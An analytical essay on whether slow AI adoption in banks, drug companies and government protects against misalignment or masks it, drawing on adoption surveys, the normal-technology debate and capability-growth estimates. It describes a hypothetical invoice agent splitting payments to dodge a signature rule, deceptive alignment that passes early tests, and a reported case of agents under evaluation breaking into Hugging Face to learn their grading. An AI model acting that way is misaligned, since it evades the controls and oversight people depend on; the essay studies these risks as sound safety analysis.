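# Slow AI adoption in regulated sectors: does it guard against misalignment or hide it?

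## What slow adoption means and how it is measured

Banks, drug companies and public services must satisfy regulators, internal validators and purchasing departments before they rely on an AI system, so they often start using AI for consequential work later than other users. People who think about AI risk disagree on whether this delay helps. Their main worry is misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended.

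Suppose a bank buys an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps by itself, to process suppliers' invoices. The agent checks each invoice against the order and recommends a payment, which a clerk then makes or refuses. After a year the bank has lost no money, and the vendor proposes that the agent make the payments itself. The bank must then decide how much weight to give the year without losses.

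A year without losses should count for something. The bank knows that the agent and the clerks together coped with that year's invoices, but it knows less about the agent alone. If the clerks turned down 400 of 50,000 recommendations, the agent may have made 400 errors that never became losses, and the bank can study them only if somebody recorded each refusal and the reason for it. If the clerks turned down none, either the agent was very good or the clerks had stopped checking, and the record of losses may look the same in both cases for a long time. Letting the agent make payments itself also adds new risks. It could pay twice after a dropped connection, and a fraudster has more to gain from studying its habits when no clerk checks its decisions. Whether a misaligned agent would behave the same way before and after the change is a harder question, and much of the dispute depends on the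 answer.

### Invention, product, adoption, diffusion

Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, and the use that follows. First, researchers invent a method, such as a way of training language models to operate other software. A company then builds a product with it, in this case the payments agent with its access rights, logs and price. Finally, the bank adopts the product. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a sector or a society, as other banks do the same. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for gradual change on the distinction between these stages. A delay at one stage is weak evidence about the pace of the others, because developers can release several new models while the bank is still running the version it validated.

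Adoption can mean several things, even within one organisation. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who work in, or closely study, American journalism, law, medicine and public services. They distinguish an organisation's choice to procure and deploy a tool from a professional's voluntary choice to consult it regularly, and both from reliance, the rate at which professionals replace their own first decision with the tool's output. One bank might license the agent for 500 clerks who ignore it, while another has ten clerks who accept whatever it proposes. Counting licences would rank the first bank well ahead on adoption, but the second is far more exposed to the agent's faults.

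Adoption can also be measured by autonomy level, which is how much a system may do without a person's approval. The agent in the example only makes recommendations, which is near the bottom of the scale. At the next level, it could queue payments that go out unless a clerk objects. Higher still, it could pay anything under £500 while clerks review a sample afterwards, and at the top it could pay any invoice without review. "Slow adoption" can mean that a bank has no agent, or that it has had one for years without raising its autonomy level.

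### Misalignment, error and misuse

Suppose the bank's agent pays out £18,000 when it should not have. It would be a plain error if the agent missed a faint decimal point on an invoice for £180.00. It would be misuse if an employee fed the agent forged invoices from a company he owns, and the agent processed them as designed. It would be misalignment if the developer had rewarded the agent during training for closing invoices quickly, and the agent split an £18,000 invoice into two payments of £9,000, bypassing the second signature the bank requires above £10,000. In this last case, the agent read the invoice correctly and did not lack skill, but it was trying to close invoices, while the bank wanted them properly authorised.

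The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better reading fixes the error and tighter access controls hinder the thief, but a more capable agent with the same aim may find better ways round the signature rule. The cases are not always easy to tell apart in practice. An agent that split the invoice because it had misunderstood the rule would leave the same two lines in the ledger, and an ordinary incident log would not show the difference. The bank would have to experiment, for instance by lowering the limit to £5,000 in a test copy and seeing whether the agent starts making payments of £4,900.

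### Where the delay comes from

Deployment friction is anything that delays or limits the use of an available system. Whether slow adoption guards against misalignment, as some people believe, depends on what happens during the delay, and that varies a good deal between types of friction.

Validation produces the most information. Staff who did not build or buy the system run it on cases with known answers and record where it fails, though they learn only about the version and situations they test. Prior approval by a public authority produces information when the authority demands evidence, such as a trial, but not during the months the application sits in a queue. Procurement mostly adds delay through tenders, contract terms and security questionnaires. It also produces information if the buyer insists on a trial with its own invoices or a contractual right to hear about failures at other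 customers.

Liability does not by itself test an AI system. It can lead an organisation to keep careful records, but it can also lead staff to avoid the tool or keep quiet about its mistakes. One person whom Yu and colleagues interviewed about public health and welfare said that when an algorithm errs, "it is harder to explain" than a human lapse. This is a reason to hold back even before anyone has measured how often the algorithm errs. Data rules protect customers and patients, but they can also limit what is learned about the system, since the developer may never see the cases in which its product failed. Old software delays adoption without testing the system. If an agent cannot connect to a payments ledger from the 1990s, the bank learns about the ledger but not about how the agent behaves.

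Staff habits affect how much evidence an organization gets about how an AI agent behaves. A clerk who distrusts the agent and checks every recommendation produces good evidence if someone collects the results, while a clerk who never opens the program produces none.

Much slow adoption has little to do with any of these. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) lists having no identified use for AI as the most common barrier, at 71% of firms, followed by limited skills and expertise at 60%. Both figures come from *AI Adoption Research*, a survey that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025. Regulation matters more in finance. Among businesses that faced unclear regulation as a barrier, 72% rated it significant, compared with 81% in finance and real estate. A low adoption figure alone does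 not distinguish a firm that is testing nothing because it has not identified a use for AI from one that is halfway through a careful trial.

### Measures that disagree

The most common measure of adoption is whether an organisation uses any AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, using panels that central banks run in three of the four countries. It found that 69% of firms use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

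Earlier estimates varied widely. Yotzov and colleagues list figures from 3% of American firms, in a 2019 survey, to 88% of organisations, in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Some of that gap is real growth, but surveys taken at nearly the same time also differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites a Census Bureau figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 and another survey's figure of about 41% of workers using generative AI for their jobs that November. A third survey in the note gives 78%, which the trade publication TechInformed describes as the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI. Counting by workers gives more weight to large firms, which are more likely to adopt AI.

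British figures show the same spread. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is the second wave of a survey that DSIT began, and is based on 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) gives the survey's main result as 32% of businesses using AI, up from 16% a year earlier. In *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported a similar figure from its own business survey, but it found a much higher one when it asked individuals.

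| What the survey counted in the UK | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using any AI | Senior executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 71% |
| Businesses using any AI | Businesses, by telephone (Ingham, on the government survey) | January to April 2026 | 32% |
| Businesses with ten or more staff using any AI | Businesses (ONS) | June 2026 | 35% |
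| Working people using AI for work or education | Individuals (ONS) | May to June 2026 | 55% |
| Businesses with ten or more staff using AI extensively | Businesses that use AI (ONS) | June 2026 | 10% of users |

The ONS attributes the high executive figure partly to the breadth of the question, since a senior manager asked about the whole firm will count any use within it. The gap between businesses and individuals may exist because employees take up tools on their own. DSIT acknowledges that its survey, which questioned whoever was responsible for technology in each business, offers no insight into this "shadow AI". That omission matters for the safety question because a clerk who pastes invoices into a chatbot at home has adopted AI without facing any of the frictions that slow adoption by the bank.

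The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect 75% of firms to use AI within three years, only six points more than now. If they are right, most of the remaining change would be in how much firms use AI, which a yes-or-no question doesn't measure.

Adoption looks lower when surveys measure how deeply businesses use AI. In the ONS survey, only one in ten AI-using businesses described their use as extensive, which is three or four in every hundred of all businesses with ten or more staff. Another measure is the share of staff who use AI, which DSIT found in 2025 averaged 30% at AI-using businesses. A regulator might prefer to count how many of a bank's processes use AI, as the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority do in their survey of financial firms. The closest measure in the general surveys is the number of kinds of AI each adopting business uses. The ONS average rose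 only from about 1.4 to about 1.6 between late 2023 and mid-2026, while the share of businesses using AI nearly tripled.

Importance to operations is a more relevant measure because it indicates how much would break if the system failed. Ingham reports that 14% of businesses in the 2026 government survey considered AI tools of high or critical importance, but her wording could mean all businesses or only those using AI. More than four in ten AI users depend heavily on the technology if the figure covers all businesses, but fewer than one business in twenty does if it covers only users. The second reading looks more likely because the neighbouring figures in her article describe businesses that use AI.

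There is less data on autonomy than on the other measures. In the 2025 wave, DSIT found that 84% of AI-using businesses applied at least some human input or checking to the output, and 2% applied none. Only 7% of adopters, or roughly one in ninety of all businesses, used agentic AI, the kind in the bank example. These figures are from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. They also reflect what managers believe about checking, not how carefully clerks check.

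By the any-use measure, finance is not slow to adopt AI. Ingham reports that 39% of finance businesses use it, a figure from the lettings group Dwelly's analysis of the government survey, compared with 32% of businesses as a whole. If finance lags, it must be in the importance of the work it gives AI and the autonomy it allows. The general surveys are poorly suited to testing this. The ONS business survey leaves out finance and insurance, public administration, and publicly provided health and education. The 2025 wave of the government survey left out public administration, education and health, and grouped all manufacturing, including drug-making, with farming, mining and energy. Evidence on the three sectors therefore has to come mostly from surveys and records specific to them.

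The bank's clean year can be interpreted in three ways. On the buffer view, slow adoption gives organisations and regulators time to find and correct failures before AI is widely used. On the mask view, slow adoption hides failures that do not appear under light, supervised use, and it leads to a late rush in which organisations that had long held back quickly adopt very capable systems. On the upstream view, the main danger arises inside AI companies or in unregulated use, before any sector's rules apply.

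## The case that slow adoption protects

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest defence of the buffer view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, but they are optimistic because much has to happen between the training of a capable model and a serious harm.

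### From capability to harm

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the view that risk arises mainly when people deploy AI, rather than when developers build it. A model can empty a bank's accounts only after someone connects it to them, and that person also decides what it may do there. They describe loss of control as happening in two steps. More capable systems first gain more power to change the world, and people then lose control of those systems. They argue that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and so concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power. An invoice agent that can only recommend payments cannot make one, however capable it is, though it could still mislead the clerk who does.

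Narayanan and Kapoor argue that consequential uses of AI also spread slowly, and that safety is a major reason. Their evidence is a list of about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, in which organisations make decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of what they will do. Examples include predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these tools use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor found none that used transformers, the design behind current language models. They argue that complex models are harder to validate, and cite a sepsis predictor that did well in internal tests and badly in hospitals. Regulators enforce some of the caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

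This is good evidence of a lag but, like a low adoption figure, weaker evidence about its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more research on the reasons. The listed examples are also all scoring tools, which an organisation typically builds around its own records. An agent that a bank can buy ready-made may spread differently.

The risk of serious errors slows developers down too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. On the buffer view, this delay protects people because each round exposes only a few of them to undiscovered faults.

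Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system must perform reliably in less critical work long before organisations trust it with consequential decisions. They use this to answer the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with that flaw would therefore never be given enough power to seize the world's resources.

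The invoice agent that splits an £18,000 bill to avoid a second signature fits this argument well. During the year when the agent only recommends payments, a clerk sees two payments of £9,000 to one supplier on one day and asks why. The bank then refuses to let the agent pay anything itself. Ordinary work has exposed the fault to someone who could stop it, with almost no harm done. But this protection requires that the clerk is still checking and that the vendor fixes the cause. If the vendor only teaches the agent to avoid identical halves, the next split may be £9,700 and £8,300 on different days.

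### Systems that behave well until they have power

Staged trust works much less well against deceptive alignment, in which a system appears aligned during evaluation or early deployment and behaves harmfully once it has enough power. This is because a deceptive system passes the early tests that a reckless robot would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers and users should handle during development and throughout deployment.

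They give several reasons. Developers already test for deception as a standard part of safety evaluation, and better AI improves detection as well as deception. Defenders can examine the inside of a model, but the target of an attack normally can't do this to the attacker. Defenders can also use several defences, many of them outside the model, so that an attack doesn't succeed just because one fails. Banks have long had such defences because they have never been able to assume that every employee is honest.

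Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that fall between trusting an agent fully and having a person approve its every action. They expect full approval either to turn the person into a rubber stamp or to lose out to cheaper, less safe competitors. Under the principle of least privilege, the invoice agent would have access only to the supplier accounts it needs. A circuit breaker would halt all payments if the day's total passed a set limit, and a delay before settlement would make each payment reversible. None of these three controls depends on knowing what the agent is trying to do.

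If an AI agent is deceptive, delay doesn't protect the bank by exposing a bad system, because the agent's first year would look the same as an honest one's. Delay then protects the bank only if people use the time to build controls and better tests. Experiments are needed to establish whether misaligned behaviour shows early. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, does not assume that it always will. Proponents of the normal-technology view wrote it with three forecasters who expect far more drastic change. Both sides agreed that AIs will remain misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations", and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They disagreed about how long outside controls will hold, with the forecasters expecting them to work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly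 superhuman.

### Does caution pay?

A cautious firm gains little if reckless rivals take its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor address this worry by comparing self-driving car companies. Waymo, which had a reputation for conservative deployment and voluntary openness about safety, had the best safety results. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence. When the essay was written, it was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics often accused of using customers as test subjects, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor left its outcome open.

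The authors believe that safety helped cause the commercial results. Cruise's loss of its licence supports this view, since it is a specific case of a company losing its position because of poor safety. The rest of the comparison is weaker. It covers four companies, one of whose outcomes was undecided at the time, and better engineering could make a company both safer and more successful without its customers caring much about safety. The authors claim only that safety was "a factor" in Uber's failure. They also give regulators a small but helpful role, since several authorities set standards and gathered evidence, and any company knew that it could lose its licence.

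That threat worked partly because people can see a car crash and know whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where recommendation algorithms may have caused wide harm but researchers still dispute how much. Social media companies competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

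Both kinds of failure can occur within one bank. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the ledger shows the amount and the recipient, and the unpaid supplier soon complains. If a lending model rejects a few hundred creditworthy applicants, the bank never learns that they would have repaid their loans, and the applicants may not know that a model was involved. A licence protects the public from the second kind of failure only if the regulator looks for it.

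Markets also don't always reward safety on their own. In the essay's examples of American meatpacking, mining and steamboats, companies competed by cutting corners while other people bore the consequences. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear the consequences themselves. Banks and drug companies already have regulators that can do the same, so the buffer view is stronger in their sectors than in most.

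### Learning from earlier adopters

A bank that adopts agents two years after its competitors can, in principle, avoid repeating their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor touch on this advantage without making it a separate argument. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading. Firms that automated their trading later did so under rules prompted by other firms' losses, whether or not they had studied the crash. Another example is a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. The failure made headlines, so other cities could learn about it.

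Most failures are less public. A late adopter can learn from one only if the early adopter notices it, traces it to the AI and tells someone, and the early adopter may have legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, takes its cases from news reports, so it favours failures that make good stories. It will probably include a chatbot that gives illegal advice but miss 400 wrong recommendations that clerks quietly rejected. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. The joint statement in Asterisk also calls for news of safety incidents to pass quickly from AI companies to the public.

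The lesson must also apply to the second organisation. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and the authors expect that developers will have to relearn some things in each sector, or even in each firm. Privacy rules can prevent firms from sharing the records that would explain a failure. A bank that waits two years may also buy a newer model, and what its competitors learned about the old one may be out of date.

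Buying the same model as everyone else solves that problem but creates another. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a weakness in one widely used model affects every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Waiting until September to adopt the model helps a second bank if the first bank finds the flaw in March. It doesn't help if the flaw goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it in October, because both banks then fail together.

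Some firms also have to go first, in work similar enough for the others to learn from and at a scale where failure is survivable. If every bank waits for the others, none of them learns anything. Economists have modelled when firms learn more by waiting and when they learn more by using a technology, but even without a model it is clear that a sector gains most when some firms adopt well before others and are willing to share what they learn.

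### Conditions the authors concede

All of this takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation would be harder if adoption were too fast for regulators to intervene in time. In April 2025 they knew of no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation applied. They called the adoption rate a key metric to track, which makes this part of their case testable. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and its own competitive pressures. They also acknowledge that market discipline is little comfort if one company's agent controls almost every consumer device, since the damage might come before the company went out of business.

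Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI. In the joint statement, they also agreed that the normal-technology view will have failed if strong AGI (AI that can do virtually everything people can) is developed and deployed within a decade.

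In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) then made a larger revision to their argument in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The incident weakens the first step of their argument, because the agents did damage without any bank or hospital having adopted them.

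The incidents also give the buffer view some support. As it predicts, the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This evidence is one-sided, though, because agents that hid their traces well would not be among the known cases.

### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. One quadrant contains people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, including many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. The opposite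 quadrant contains people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want to limit AI to fit them. The three researchers place themselves in the quadrant that takes both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

They write that slowing change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts", but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. In medicine, they agree that years-long clinical trials may limit AI's benefits more than drug discovery does. They then ask how regulators might change and whether testing could be faster, for instance through more computer simulation.

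Kapoor and colleagues therefore give only qualified support to a defender of slow adoption. The 2025 essay had already warned that excessive caution has its own risks, because when governments offer no good tool for tax and welfare questions, people turn to commercial chatbots, which are less accountable. Kapoor and colleagues also give self-improvement more attention than the original essay did. They plan to test regularly whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and report that in the first results expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They describe alignment as one of a broad set of defences and want resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, to become central.

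### Slow diffusion and the size of the danger

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critic accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion but denies that it matters, because slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". The critic argues that their essay uses slow adoption to make AI's impact look small. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The critic replies that a survey of adults leaves out use by companies' own software and probably misses the heaviest individual users.

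Narayanan and Kapoor had answered much of the charge of understatement in the guide, where they wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane and that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Their claim is about how quickly AI's effects arrive, and a slow change can still be enormous, as electrification was. The charge therefore does not address their main argument, but it is a good reason not to be reassured by a low adoption figure about what a model could do.

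The critic's point about access is stronger. The essay's staged tests depend on organisations withholding consequential work until a system has proved itself, but the critic points out that the US armed forces already use AI widely and that many people let it answer their messages without reading them. The authors can reply that they excluded the military and that most AI use in high-risk fields is routine. In the guide, they cite a survey in which most American doctors used AI, often to transcribe notes, while about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The reply holds for those doctors in that year, but the figures are two years old and AI changes quickly. Excluding the military also leaves out one of the users whose mistakes would matter most.

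The critic adds that a model could be dangerous without being error-prone, because a single failure could be enough. Staged adoption cannot rule out such a failure, but it can reduce the number of bad systems that reach powerful positions, and outside controls can limit what any one of them does there. The disagreement is therefore about how well those controls would work against a very capable system. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor treat these as largely separate arguments, and write in the guide that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. A bank could thus take ten years to trust its agent with payments and still be unsafe afterwards, if its controls only work on agents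 that are not trying to get round them.

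## The case that slow adoption hides problems

The buffer view depends on organisations learning while they wait. On the mask view, many learn very little and end up less prepared than their clean records suggest. The most developed version of this argument is about government. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the US federal government uses AI less than private companies do and will probably fall further behind.

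### A government that cannot keep up

Governments adopt AI slowly because they have too few technical staff, slow procurement, and old computer systems, and because officials take a personal risk by trying something new and gain little if it works. Forethought expects most of these obstacles to persist. Meanwhile, companies that use AI well earn money and experience that make the next system easier to adopt. Forethought acknowledges that the gap between government and these companies might not widen if AI became a top national priority, if progress stalled, or if the government took more direct control of AI development.

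Falling behind matters because governments may need AI to deal with AI. Regulators may need new tools to check the safety of advanced models, or to supervise large numbers of agents, while events are moving faster than usual. *The Government Doesn't Have the Roofing Permit AI*, a blog post, gives an everyday example. Government offices hold down demand for things like construction permits partly by making applications tedious. Once applicants can use AI to fill in the forms, the tedium no longer deters them, and the offices receive more applications than they can handle.

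Forethought is more worried that AI companies and AI systems will take consequential actions that no regulator understands. An agency can't fix this quickly because it must first hire and vet people, train existing staff and update sensitive systems. Until then, it depends on its suppliers. Officials who can't compare products or run a system themselves are poorly equipped to oversee the company that sells it, and they may come to rely on AI that someone has secretly shaped to advance an agenda.

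Forethought warns of two bad outcomes. In one, the government never adopts AI on any scale and becomes largely ineffective. In the other, agencies hold back until a crisis or a change of political priorities, then rush to install advanced systems with too little testing. Forethought thinks that adoption also becomes riskier with time, even when it isn't rushed. It expects AI systems to act more on their own and the world to become less stable, so that each failure does more harm. It also expects fewer suppliers, which would weaken the government's bargaining power.

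Hasty adoption has dangers too, so Forethought rejects a blanket push for speed. Several of its proposals would make adoption both faster and safer. Agencies could fast-track systems that another agency has already vetted, pay technical staff competitive salaries, and repair their data and old software. Other proposals would mainly reduce risk. These include in-house testing of models for high-stakes work, research on AI security, and backup systems with staff who can take over if automation fails. Forethought wants these safeguards to be few and easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, and clumsy ones can make a system look safe when the underlying problem remains. The remaining proposals would speed up adoption in selected agencies, including those responsible for AI testing, cyber security and export controls.

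Forethought also wants contingency plans in case none of this works. If state capacity collapses, independent auditors, state governments or other countries might take over some of the work. In case agencies rush to adopt AI, it suggests standby teams of experts they could borrow at short notice, protocols for installing systems quickly but carefully, and continuous testing of current products so that buyers have results to consult.

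### When a lack of incidents looks like safety

Forethought's essay is about capacity and leaves out a simpler way slow adoption could mislead people. An organisation that uses AI very little will have few incidents, however good or bad the system is, and its managers may take the low number as evidence of safety. If the invoice agent mishandles one invoice in 5,000, a bank that gives it 200 a month will wait an average of about two years for the first mistake, while one that gives it 4,000 will wait five or six weeks.

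The mistake can then spread. The first bank's risk committee records two years without an incident. The vendor quotes that record to other banks, and the regulator, counting reports across the sector, sees fewer problems in banking than elsewhere. The figures are all accurate, but nobody has divided incidents by the number of uses. Cautious organisations also tend to start with easy cases and low autonomy, so even a long record may cover little of the work they later hand over.

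This argument describes how people might reason, but they don't have to reason this way. Banks employ validators partly to check how many cases a record covers. Reporting the number of uses and the autonomy level alongside the incidents would take little effort and remove much of the false reassurance. The argument therefore applies most to organisations that adopt slowly and keep poor records.

### How large the step becomes

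Models also improve while an organisation stands still. Capability overhang is the gap between what available systems can do and what an organisation uses them for. OpenAI uses the term for lost benefits. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it, and its *Ending the Capability Overhang* measures it by comparing typical users with the heaviest ones. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, warned that countries on the wrong side of the gap might find it hard to recover. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that more use would primarily benefit OpenAI. On the view that slow adoption hides problems, the overhang is a hazard because an organisation may close it all at once.

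To estimate how large that step could be, suppose that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, doubles every T months. A bank that keeps the same system for L months and then buys the best one available has skipped L/T doublings, so the new system can complete tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. With a lag of 24 months, that is 16 times as long if T = 6 and 4 times as long if T = 12. If the old system could do half an hour of a clerk's work, the new one could do eight hours in the first case and two hours in the second.

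These values are illustrative. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the step would be about 11-fold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would make it 64-fold. Because T is in the exponent, modest differences in it produce very different steps.

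The calculation at least doesn't rely on estimates of how long the tasks take people, which are the least certain part of the data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the figures to allow for this uncertainty. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even so, a 10% error in a doubling time (T) of six months would put the 16-fold step between about 12-fold and 22-fold.

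T may also be changing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The finding also concerns a general index of capability, which may not grow at the same rate as task length. If T fell from six months to three halfway through a two-year lag, the bank would skip six doublings instead of four.

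Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a much less dramatic picture from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. One extrapolation from benchmarks implies that in September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A bank's work is messy, like OpenAI's, so Naam's figures are probably a better guide to the step a bank would face, although they come from AI research rather than work on invoices.

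The same proportional increase in task length can mean different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The kind of task also matters. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. An agency might therefore find that a new model is far better at matching payments to records but only slightly better at weighing a disputed benefits claim.

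The length of a task matters mainly for supervision. A clerk who used to see the result of half an hour's work now sees the result of a whole day's, so more can go wrong before the clerk sees it. A model that can work for a day is not necessarily more dangerous than one that can work for half an hour. It may be better behaved, and the harm it can do depends on what the bank lets it access.

The formula also assumes that the bank stops upgrading and then moves straight to the newest system. If T is six months, a bank that stays two years behind but upgrades every six months only doubles the length of task it hands over each time. Measured in hours, this bank still falls further behind, as Forethought expects of any fixed lag when capabilities grow faster than linearly. It might use half-hour agents when the best can manage eight hours, and eight-hour agents two years later when the best can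 manage 128. But its staff never face a 16-fold step. An organisation can therefore adopt late and still avoid the danger, which comes from pausing upgrades and then skipping to the newest system.

### Staff who have never supervised a weaker system

Supervising AI takes practice. Forethought argues that gradual adoption gives agencies time to build expertise, invest in safeguards and test their systems repeatedly. At the bank, clerks who have refused 400 bad recommendations know what a bad one looks like. The IT department knows which log entries it needs to reconstruct a payment, and who may switch the agent off at a weekend. A bank that never used the weaker agent would have to learn all this while a stronger one was making payments.

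Some of this experience becomes outdated, though. A clerk who learned to catch misread decimal points may keep looking for them in an agent that no longer makes that mistake, and miss an error that looks more plausible. People who work with a harmless agent for two years can also stop checking its work. Forethought concedes that steady adoption could similarly make officials less alert to the risks, or make them want more automation than government can safely handle.

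Logs, access rights and the authority to halt an agent probably carry over best from one AI system to the next. An organisation can practise using them in a test environment before any real payment depends on them. A bank can therefore learn quickly how to supervise AI, even if it is slow to give AI consequential work.

### Objections and replies

In online discussions of Forethought's essay, one reader argued that faster adoption would make officials dependent on AI and so less willing to restrict it, because restrictions would disrupt their own work. For example, a government that ran on Microsoft Office would be slow to ban it even if it turned out to be dangerous. The essay's author, replying in a personal capacity, shared the worry but thought it would be worse for a government to use no AI, because it would then regulate AI badly or leave the job to private actors. The author also thought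 a government would be easier to influence if it had no expertise of its own or only one supplier. Another reader expected a government that uses a product to understand its faults better. Both effects seem plausible, and an agency can understand AI better and depend on it less by using several suppliers and keeping staff who can still do the work by hand.

The first reader also asked why a conspicuous failure would make agencies rush to adopt the technology that had just failed. The author explained that the failure would be in the old way of working. A foreign state might break into government computers and expose how weak they were, or an attack might succeed because an agency had acted too slowly. Such a crisis would discredit caution, which makes the late rush more plausible.

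The essay claims that gradual adoption is much safer than a rapid scale-up. Asked for evidence, the author did not defend the claim further, despite being more confident of it than of most other points. This is a serious gap, because slow adoption is worse than steady adoption only if the final rush does more harm than the delay prevented.

Some readers doubted that a lack of capacity was the real obstacle. One argued that governments fail to regulate AI because they are unwilling, and that buying AI for officials gives AI companies more revenue and speeds up development. The author replied that regulation needs both willingness and competence, and that the companies get far more of their money from private customers and investors than from government.

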